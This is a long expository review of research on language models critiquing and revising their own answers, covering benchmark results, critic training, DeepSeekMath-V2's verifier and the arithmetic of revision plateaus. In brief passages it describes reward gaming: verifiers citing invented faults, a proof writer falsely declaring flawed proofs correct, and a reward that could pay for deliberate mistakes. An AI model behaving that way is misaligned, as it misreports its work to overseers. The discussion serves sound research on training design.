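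Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five turns on each problem. After each turn, GPT-4.1 checked the answer against the checklist, and the answer counted as a success only if it met every item. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and decided for itself whether to keep revising. In guided refinement, it received the items that its last answer had failed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided refinement |
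|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in self-refinement but gained only 1.8 points over five turns. Across all 34 models, the change ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. Some gains in particular fields were larger, such as Claude Opus 4.1's 7.8 points in law, but most models barely improved in science and mathematics.

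The guidance behind the high guided scores came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for grading, so the models were told which points they had missed before they revised. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 98.4 per cent shows that it can carry out specific requests. The score is little evidence of how the model would do with an ordinary critic, who has to find the faults without the checklist.

In another, more informative experiment, Lee and colleagues showed two models the full checklist without saying which items the answer had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 per cent by the fifth turn, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 4.7 to 48.2 per cent. For both models, seeing the criteria closed about 70 per cent of the gap between self-refinement and full guidance. Once they had the criteria, the models could find and fix many of the faults themselves.

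Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise but struggle to identify what needs revising. That is right, but there are two possible reasons for the struggle. A model may overlook something it would recognise as a fault if it were pointed out, or it may lack information about which points the grader requires. The checklist experiment suggests that much of the difficulty on RefineBench comes from this missing information. When Lee and colleagues supplied only half of the checklist items as feedback, models dealt well with those items and still struggled with the rest.

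### Results on 2026 models

Newer models still need outside information. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and gave each model up to five attempts at a task. In one part of the study, five models each did 30 tasks that called for specialist knowledge and had long lists of requirements. The study counted how many of the requirements missed in a model's first answer were met in its best later attempt.

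| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a fresh, independent attempt | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Critiques led to twice as many repaired requirements when the critic had seen the grading criteria. Without the criteria, a critique helped no more than trying again. Because the critic in the last row had seen the criteria, as in RefineBench, that result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

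Some of the requirements were also very hard to guess. In one task, the model had to play a strength coach for women, and a user who played on a men's netball team asked for a training plan. The model correctly declined but still failed, because the criteria required it to state explicitly that the user's gender was the reason. A critic who had not read that requirement would probably have found nothing wrong.

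The same model could write the answers and critique them. When Claude Opus 4.7 critiqued its own answers with access to the criteria, it completed half of the specialist tasks within five attempts, compared with 7 per cent in five independent attempts.

In programming, telling a model only that its code had failed was sometimes enough to help it improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher over five attempts with this message than with independent attempts, because it could often work out the cause by itself. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained almost nothing from the same message. How much detail a critique needs therefore depends on how much the model can work out alone.

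On open-ended tasks, a poor critic can be worse than none. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model acted as a judge and guided one revision of each answer by Qwen3.8-27B. The system delivered the revision only if the judge approved it, but the judge approved revisions that did not help. A separate, larger model compared the delivered answers with answers written without feedback. It preferred the delivered answers 46.9 per cent of the time across six benchmarks, where 50 per cent would mean no difference, and 48.7 per cent of the time on the open-ended part of RefineBench.

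Xu and colleagues got better results by testing critics before using them. They took existing answers and damaged each in one specific way, for instance by deleting required content or adding an unsupported claim. A good critic should score the original above the damaged copy. They then chose the critic with the highest accuracy on its *worst* type of damage, so that skill at spotting easy faults could not make up for missing others. Revisions guided by this critic raised the average preference to 57.2 per cent. However, the critic relied partly on a much larger model, because some of its criteria came from comparing Qwen's answers with that model's.

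### Training a critic

Developers can also train a model to criticise. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques that would help people evaluate summaries. The researchers treated the ability to tell good answers from bad ones as separate from the ability to give feedback that helps improve answers. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code written by ChatGPT.

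*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the obvious way to train a critic, which is to reward it whenever the revised answer is right. The experiments used small models, mathematics problems with known answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that earned high rewards. The critic became overly cautious, so it helped keep right answers from being changed to wrong ones but did not get much better at correcting wrong answers.

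They then rewarded the critic five times as much for getting a wrong answer corrected as for keeping a right one. This made the critic recommend changes too often, which put more right answers at risk. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Xi and colleagues solved this by training the two skills in order. They first rewarded the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right, then for successful revisions, while still giving a smaller reward for correct verdicts. On a set of competition problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 45.7 per cent without a critic, 54.1 per cent with the best rival trained critic, and 58.4 per cent with theirs. Their critic's verdicts were correct 85 per cent of the time, compared with at most 71 per cent for the rivals. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice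 algebra problems, the gain over using no critic was only 2.4 points.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Critique-RL needs problems with a known final answer. A proof has no such answer to check, and a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek set out to train a critic, which they call a verifier, for whole proofs.

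They started with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier read a problem and a proof, listed any faults and gave a grade $s'$. If the experts' grade was $s$, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

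provided it kept to the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real mistake. Suppose the third step of a proof divides by zero, and the experts gave the proof 0. A verifier that also gives 0, but reports a nonexistent mistake in the fifth step, receives the full reward. The false critique would do no harm in a filter, because the bad proof is still blocked, but in a loop it would lead the writer to revise a sound step and leave the division by zero in place.

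Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to check the first. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses according to whether the faults were real and whether they justified the grade, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce those judgments. Its score $R_{\text{meta}}$ became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

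Because the terms are multiplied together, a correct grade supported by invented faults now gets little or no reward. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Shao and colleagues then trained a proof writer, using the verifier's grade as the reward. The writer could act on outside criticism, but when they asked it to produce a proof and evaluate it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

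They changed the reward so that honesty paid. The writer now had to follow each proof with an analysis of its own, and received

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{analysis}},$$

again provided that the format was right. $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's grade for the proof. $R_{\text{analysis}}$ is high if the writer's own grade matches the verifier's and the faults it reports are real. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns 0, while the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24. For a proof that deserves 0.5, claiming perfection earns at most 0.50 and an honest assessment up to 0.62. Only a perfect proof that the writer recognises as perfect earns 1, so the writer does best by finding and fixing its faults before it finishes.

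As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every reported fault. A proof received the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no reported fault survived. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human graders. Like the rest of the method, it relies on the fact that a reported fault is easier to confirm than to discover.

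The finished model can write proofs and critique them in a loop. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it until it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts. The average grade rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. However, the grades came from the verifier used to train the model, and a model may learn to satisfy its verifier without improving by any other standard.

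The search for the hardest contests was much larger. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round, the system kept the 64 proofs with the best average grades and paired each with eight analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The model wrote a new proof from each pair, or 512 revisions per round. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or as soon as one proof passed all 64 checks.

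Mathematicians, not the verifier, graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human contestant. The search combined critique with large-scale sampling and selection, so we can't tell from these scores how much the critiques contributed. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof but had not repaired them.

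## The revision step: repairing a draft without breaking it

A reviser has to fix the fault identified in the critique and leave the rest unchanged. A reviser that does both can produce answers that filtering would almost never find, because an answer that is very rare as a first draft may be likely once the model has a nearly correct draft and a critique of it.

### Ten requirements

Suppose an answer has ten requirements, and a fresh draft meets each one independently with probability 1/2. The draft meets all ten with probability $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$, so even a perfect filter needs 1,024 drafts on average to find one that does.

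Now suppose a loop keeps the parts that are right and redraws only the parts that failed. A requirement is still unmet after $t$ drafts only if it has failed $t$ times in a row, which has probability $2^{-t}$. All ten are met by then with probability $(1-2^{-t})^{10}$. The average number of drafts, counting the first, is the sum over $t$ of the chance that $t$ drafts were not enough:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left[1-\left(1-2^{-t}\right)^{10}\right] \approx 4.7.$$

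By the fifth draft, the loop has a complete answer 73 per cent of the time. Five independent drafts include a complete answer about 0.5 per cent of the time, and the best of the five meets 6.8 requirements on average.

The reviser in this example is no more skilled than the original writer, since it also fails half the time on each requirement it attempts. The loop needs fewer drafts than the filter because it doesn't have to meet every requirement at once. With only one requirement, this advantage disappears, and both methods need two drafts on average.

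The calculation assumes that the critic finds every fault and that repairs break nothing. If the critic always misses one of the ten requirements, the loop stops when the other nine are met, and the answer meets all ten only half the time.

Repairs that damage other parts of the draft are also a problem. Suppose each revision still fixes a failed requirement half the time, but also has a fixed probability of breaking each requirement that was already met. The loop stops at the first draft that meets every requirement.

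| Chance of breaking each requirement already met | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 10.6 |
| 20% | 34 |
| 50% | 1,024 |

Even a breakage rate of 10 per cent makes it much harder to complete a draft that meets nine of its ten requirements. The next revision must fix the last fault without breaking any of the other nine, which happens 19 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if nothing broke. At a breakage rate of 50 per cent, the revision preserves none of the draft's progress, and the loop is equivalent to filtering with redrawing.

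### Self-Refine in 2023

Self-Refine was an early test of how well models could do this without training. Madaan and colleagues ran it for up to four rounds on seven tasks. The critique prompt contained sample drafts with good critiques, and the revision prompt added the improved version of each sample. These were the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
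| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue figures add up to 100 because judges compared the two versions directly. They preferred the revised reply about three times as often as the original. A revision that changed nothing of value would have scored about 50, so the effect is large, but it does not mean that the replies became three times as good.

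GPT-4 had little room to improve in mathematics, but GPT-3.5 did not improve either, staying at 64.1 per cent. This was mostly because the critiques missed errors. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source could identify wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Madaan and colleagues also read 35 runs in mathematics and code optimisation that had failed to improve the draft. In 33 per cent of them the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61 per cent it suggested an unsuitable fix. The reviser misapplied a good critique in only 6 per cent. They also read 35 successful runs, and in a third of these the reviser improved the draft even though the critique was partly wrong.

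A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, could not revise reliably even when given correct critiques. It repeated its draft or made up a conversation instead. Critiques also helped more on some tasks than others. When ChatGPT revised without a critique, its score for reversing sentiment fell from 43.2 to 0, but its score for making code faster fell only from 27.5 to 24.8.

### Gains that came from the test setup

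Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that several of the reported gains came from how researchers had set up their tests. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version the model had no outside help, while in the other a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when they matched.

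| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no help | Correct answer decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answer to decide when to revise. Regressions are impossible in this setup because the loop changes only wrong answers, so even a model that replaced them with random guesses would score higher. The setup doesn't reflect real use, since a user who already had the correct answer would not need the model.

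Without that help, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to 74.7 per cent of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the critique prompt also affected accuracy. After one round, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0 to 43.5 per cent when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0 per cent when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. None of the wordings that Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

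Huang and colleagues had a different objection to Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, which did not use correct answers to stop the loop in its main tests. In the task with 20 to 30 required concepts, the first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include *all* of them, but the critique prompt asked for the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, ChatGPT covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts in one call. The original loop had reached 67.0 per cent in seven calls, and running it on the better first drafts lowered their coverage to 75.1 per cent.

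Of the seven tasks, this one is closest to the ten-requirements example, so its result is a reason for caution about that example. A loop can look good because its critic has information that could have been given to the writer, much as the checklist helped on RefineBench. The dialogue results may have a similar weakness, but Huang and colleagues did not rerun them. They accept that models may be better at judging tone or safety than at finding errors in their own reasoning.

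Schuff and colleagues had encountered the stopping problem in 2021, with their system that adjusts an answer's scores instead of writing a critique. They tested it on questions that require combining information from two Wikipedia articles. Small adjustments gave small, steady gains, while larger ones helped at first and then made the answers worse. Using the correct answer to stop each run at its best point raised F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 9.6 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the first change of answer.

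Schuff and colleagues also had 55 people answer questions with the system's help. People did better when they saw the sequence of revised answers than when they saw one answer or the system's top three. However, the study also used the correct answers to help decide when to stop each sequence, so it shows how useful revision could be if the system could stop at the right point without that help.

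A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, and that it can also work after large-scale fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour.

### Training a model to revise

Google DeepMind's SCoRe was an early success in training models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer 500 competition mathematics problems twice. In the second prompt, they told the model that its first answer might contain an error, but not whether it did. Repairs and regressions are shares of all 500 problems.

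| Method | First answer | Second answer | Repairs | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, the model spoiled 30 per cent of its right answers and repaired about 10 per cent of its wrong ones. After SCoRe, it spoiled about 2 per cent and repaired 14.5 per cent. The net effect of revising went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, and 14.4 points of that 15.6-point improvement came from fewer regressions. In mathematics, then, the model mainly learned not to spoil right answers. In programming, repairs also improved substantially. Training a different Gemini model nearly doubled repairs on HumanEval, from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent, and lowered regressions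 from 4.9 to 3.0.

Simpler training had failed in two ways. A model trained on a fixed set of old mistakes got better at correcting those, but worse at correcting the new mistakes it made as training changed it. Models also learned to stop revising. When Kumar and colleagues added training examples in which a right answer stayed right, one fine-tuned model scored 55.0 per cent on both attempts, and its second attempt fixed no wrong answers and spoiled no right ones.

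Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solved the problem of outdated mistakes, but the model still learned not to revise. A model can earn a high reward on its training problems by fixing its first answer, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Only learning to fix answers helps when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong, but the reward doesn't favour it.

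SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty based on KL divergence keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can then improve its score only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

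$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. A repair earns $1+\alpha$, keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong one earns 0, and a regression costs $\alpha$.

With this bonus, a model could earn more reward by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. Once the reward for the first answer is added, two right answers earn 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1+\alpha$, which is more than 2 if $\alpha$ is above 1. The results show no sign of deliberate mistakes, since first answers were right 60.0 per cent of the time with or without the bonus. The bonus raised the accuracy of second answers from 62.6 to 64.4 per cent.

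Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, and they note that later rounds may not work as well.

In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write programs. During training, the model writes a program, reflects on possible bugs and improvements, and writes a new version, while a test suite scores every version. The reward goes up when a revision improves the score and down when a revision lowers it. The reward also includes a penalty for making no progress on a program that still fails, and a bonus for reaching a good program in few rounds. After training, the model works without the tests.

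| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | ReflexiCoder, one attempt | ReflexiCoder, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 70.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

On most of these benchmarks, a single attempt achieves nearly all the gain. Reflection adds between 0.2 and 1.9 points, and its 1.2-point gain on HumanEval is two of the 164 problems. These gains may not come entirely from revising, because turning reflection on also changes the prompt for the first program.

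Rewarding improvement during training still seems to matter, because it makes the first program better. Without that part of the reward, the single-attempt score on LiveCodeBench fell from 52.2 to 39.2 per cent. With it, the model apparently learned to avoid mistakes it would otherwise have had to correct. The model also used exactly one round of reflection on every HumanEval problem and on all but one of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems, although the reward allowed up to five rounds without a penalty.

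### Revising many drafts and then voting

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of the unreliable revisions that models produce without special training. For each mathematics problem, a model writes eight independent answers and takes each through four rounds. In every round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and then corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final answers decides the result.

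To measure what the critiques contributed, Bilal and colleagues also ran the procedure without them, so that the correction step saw only the solution.

| Model and test | Vote on first answers | Rewriting without critique | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
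| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |

For the small model on MATH500, rewriting accounts for 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained and the critiques for 2.4. Because rewriting alone gained so much, many first answers were probably unfinished or badly formatted, though Bilal and colleagues do not test this. The critiques also helped a little in most of the other comparisons, but made no difference for the larger model on one set of contest problems. The full procedure generates 104 texts per problem, compared with eight for the simple vote, so these figures do not show that revising is a better use of computing power than drawing more answers.

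Bilal and colleagues counted repairs (wrong answers made right) and regressions (right answers made wrong) in two ways. When they compared the majority answer from round to round, repairs continued and regressions stayed limited. When they compared each of the eight solutions just before and just after the correction step, regressions outnumbered repairs for some models and rounds.

Voting can give a good result even when the average revision is bad, because wrong solutions often end at different answers, which splits their votes. In a geometry problem with the answer 28°, five of the eight solutions ended at 28°, and the other three at 112°, 62° and 152°. The solution that ended at 112° had been right after the second and third rounds and went wrong in the fourth, but the vote still returned 28°.

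One of the five right solutions is the paper's main example of a successful correction, but it is unconvincing. The answer was already 28° before the critique. The critique proposed the equation $124 + x + 90 = 180$, which would make the angle negative. The corrected solution did not use this equation and reached 28° again, but by treating the wrong two angles of an isosceles triangle as equal. Counting right and wrong final answers misses revisions that keep the answer but damage the reasoning.

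### Asking for an objection and a synthesis

A reviser that receives a critique may give in to it even when the draft was right. In the version of dialectical prompting by Abdali and colleagues, the model instead writes an opposing view by imagining a person who has noticed a defect in the current answer. It then writes a synthesis that explains how the two views agree and where they differ. The synthesis can therefore keep whatever was right in the draft.

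The opposing view is required because a model that is confident in its answer tends to repeat it when asked only to reconsider. But a model that must object to a correct answer will invent a flaw, and the synthesis step must then reject the objection as unfounded.

Abdali and colleagues compared this method with Self-Refine and with single-pass prompts, using five models and four benchmarks. It did best on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, where it beat Self-Refine with every model.

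| Model | Self-Refine | Dialectical prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| Phi-4 | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.4% | 78.4% |

The other results were mixed. On GSM8K's standard grade-school problems, the lead over Self-Refine was at most 0.9 points. On GSM-hard, Qwen3-8B gained 7.3 points over Self-Refine, while GPT-4o lost 0.9. On MMLU Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects, GPT-4o-mini gained 4.6 points, GPT-4o tied and Phi-4 lost 0.2.

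These scores are slightly biased towards the dialectical method, because Abdali and colleagues ran it with two randomness settings and reported the better score for each benchmark. They also did not compare it with a majority vote, or test the objection and the synthesis separately. The results are evidence that a structured objection can work better than Self-Refine's critique on some problems, but they don't show that the synthesis is the reason.

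Abdali and colleagues also used the method to generate ideas in mathematics, physics, economics and philosophy. Their panel of models judged the results, and no experts assessed whether the ideas were true or already known. The most novel syntheses came early. In later rounds, the model had more trouble producing a meaningful objection and sometimes repeated an old one. Abdali and colleagues read this as a sign that the idea had become comprehensive and stable, but a model that had run out of objections would behave the same way.

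## Why repeated rounds stop helping

Each round of revision corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. As accuracy rises, the model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If the share of wrong answers it corrects and the share of right answers it spoils stay constant from round to round, accuracy levels off where each round spoils as many answers as it corrects.

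### The arithmetic of a plateau

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, turned this into a formula with two rates. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right after one more round. The critique score, CS, is the chance that a round turns a wrong answer into a right one. If $Acc_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ rounds, then

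$$Acc_t = CL \cdot Acc_{t-1} + CS \cdot (1 - Acc_{t-1}).$$

Suppose CL is 0.95, CS is 0.20, and a model starts with 600 right answers to 1,000 questions. The first round spoils 5 per cent of the 600 right answers, or 30, and repairs 20 per cent of the 400 wrong ones, or 80. That leaves 650 right. The second round spoils 32.5 on average and repairs 70, bringing the total to 687.5. With 800 right answers, a round would spoil 40 and repair 40, so accuracy can't rise past 80 per cent.

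To find this ceiling in general, set $Acc_t$ and $Acc_{t-1}$ both equal to $Upp$ and solve:

$$Upp = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}.$$

Subtracting $Upp$ from both sides of the first equation shows that every round multiplies the distance from the ceiling by the same number, $a = CL - CS$. After $t$ rounds,

$$Acc_t = Upp - a^t\,(Upp - Acc_0).$$

In the example $a$ is 0.75, so each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance. Under the same formula, a model that starts above 80 per cent gets worse.

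| Round | Start at 60%, CL = 0.95 | Start at 85%, CL = 0.95 | Start at 60%, CL = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 81.2% | 86.9% |

The last column shows a loop with a perfect verifier, which stops as soon as an answer is right, as in the loops that Huang and colleagues criticised. CL is then 1, and the formula becomes

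$$Acc_t = 1 - (1 - CS)^t\,(1 - Acc_0),$$

which approaches 100 per cent as long as CS is above zero. Each round simply gives every wrong answer another chance, as redrawing does with a perfect filter.

Without such a verifier, the ceiling depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the regression rate. In the example, the model repairs 20 per cent of wrong answers and breaks 5 per cent of right ones, a ratio of four to one, so it ends with four right answers for every wrong one. Halving the regression rate or doubling the repair rate would raise the ceiling to 89 per cent, but the loop would reach it in fewer rounds with the doubled repair rate.

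### Ceilings of real models

The two rates come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Models answered each question, then answered it again with their first answer in view. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The last column applies the formula to the measured rates.

| Model | First answer | After one round | CL | CS | Implied ceiling |
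|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 14.5% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 95.9% | 5.6% | 58% |

Repeated revision moves GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo toward almost the same accuracy. This is an improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but a decline for GPT-4 Turbo, which starts above that level. DeepSeek-7B also loses accuracy, even though it rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one, because it almost never corrects its wrong answers.

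Models often start above the ceiling. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one round of revision on 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. But it had started at 89 per cent accuracy, with more than eight right answers for every wrong one, so it lost 159 right answers and gained 122.

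The wording of the prompt can change the accuracy ceiling substantially. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors in its GSM8K answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected (CS) rose by only 3 points, while the share of correct answers it kept (CL) fell from 91.7 to 77.7 per cent. These changes lower the implied ceiling from 84 to 68 per cent. In the 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues tried the prompt "Are you sure?" on the same model and dataset, and accuracy fell with each round towards a ceiling below its starting point.

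Whether repeated rounds help also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 could improve its answers to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) by self-refinement but gained only 0.8 points in five turns on RefineBench.

### How far to trust the formula

Yang and colleagues tested the formula with eight models, eight datasets and five rounds of revision, although they ran only some of the 64 combinations. They measured CL and CS in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predicted curves were close to the real ones. They also gave Llama3-8B prepared sets of answers, with anywhere from none to all of them right, and accuracy converged to the same value each time.

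*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applied the same predictive model to a small reasoning model on five mathematics benchmarks. The predicted ceilings were off by an average of 2.88 percentage points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about 7 points on the other two, which is more than many loops gain.

The assumption that CL and CS stay constant is probably one source of error. Yang and colleagues checked it only for Llama3-8B, where both rates barely moved. In general, CS should fall over successive rounds, because a loop fixes the easy mistakes first, leaving the hard ones.

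Suppose a model can never solve 400 of 1,000 questions and starts with 300 of the other 600 right. In each round, it keeps 95 per cent of the right answers on those 600 and repairs 45 per cent of the wrong ones. The first round repairs 135 of the 700 wrong answers, or 19 per cent, which gives a predicted ceiling of 79 per cent under the formula. The true ceiling is 54 per cent, because the model can reach 90 per cent on the 600 questions but will stay at zero on the rest. The repair rate across all wrong answers drops to 14 per cent in the second round and 10 per cent in the third. The experiment with prepared answers would not reveal this problem, because each question would still reach its own ceiling regardless of its starting answer.

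Real questions do differ this much. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran many parallel loops of up to 80 rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model on nine AIME problems that it had failed even with a majority vote over 128 answers. A vote over the loops solved five of them. On two of the five, accuracy quickly settled at a high level. On two others it settled just as quickly, but many loops still had wrong answers. On the fifth it climbed very slowly, so stopping after five or ten rounds would have missed most of the improvement. Wang and colleagues tried to predict separate rates for each question, but the predictions were too unstable to use, so they went back to averages for each dataset.

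The formula also assumes that only the latest answer affects the next one. Yang and colleagues ensured this by not showing the model any earlier answers. In a loop that keeps the full record, as Self-Refine does, the rates might change as the record grows. Yang and colleagues' prompt also just repeated the question, without asking for a critique. The formula still applies to loops with a written critique, but the rates could be quite different.

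### When the text itself stops changing

Accuracy can level off while individual answers keep changing. When Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems, Zhang found that it corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, so accuracy barely changed. OLMo-3-7B got 533 problems right both before and after revision, but it corrected no wrong answers and made no correct ones wrong. Asked whether to keep or change each answer, it either chose to keep it or gave no clear choice, in which case the program kept it.

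Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, studied this second kind of plateau in prose. They took 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference and had GPT-5.5 revise each one ten times, always starting from the latest version. After each round they measured the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one version into the next, as a share of the longer version's length. At the model's default settings, the average for the step after version $t$ closely followed

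$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070.$$

By this curve, the first revision changes about 6.5 per cent of the text. Later revisions approach a floor of 0.7 per cent, which consists of small changes, such as hyphens and minor rephrasing, that continue indefinitely. The part of the edit above this floor shrinks by about 60 per cent with each round.

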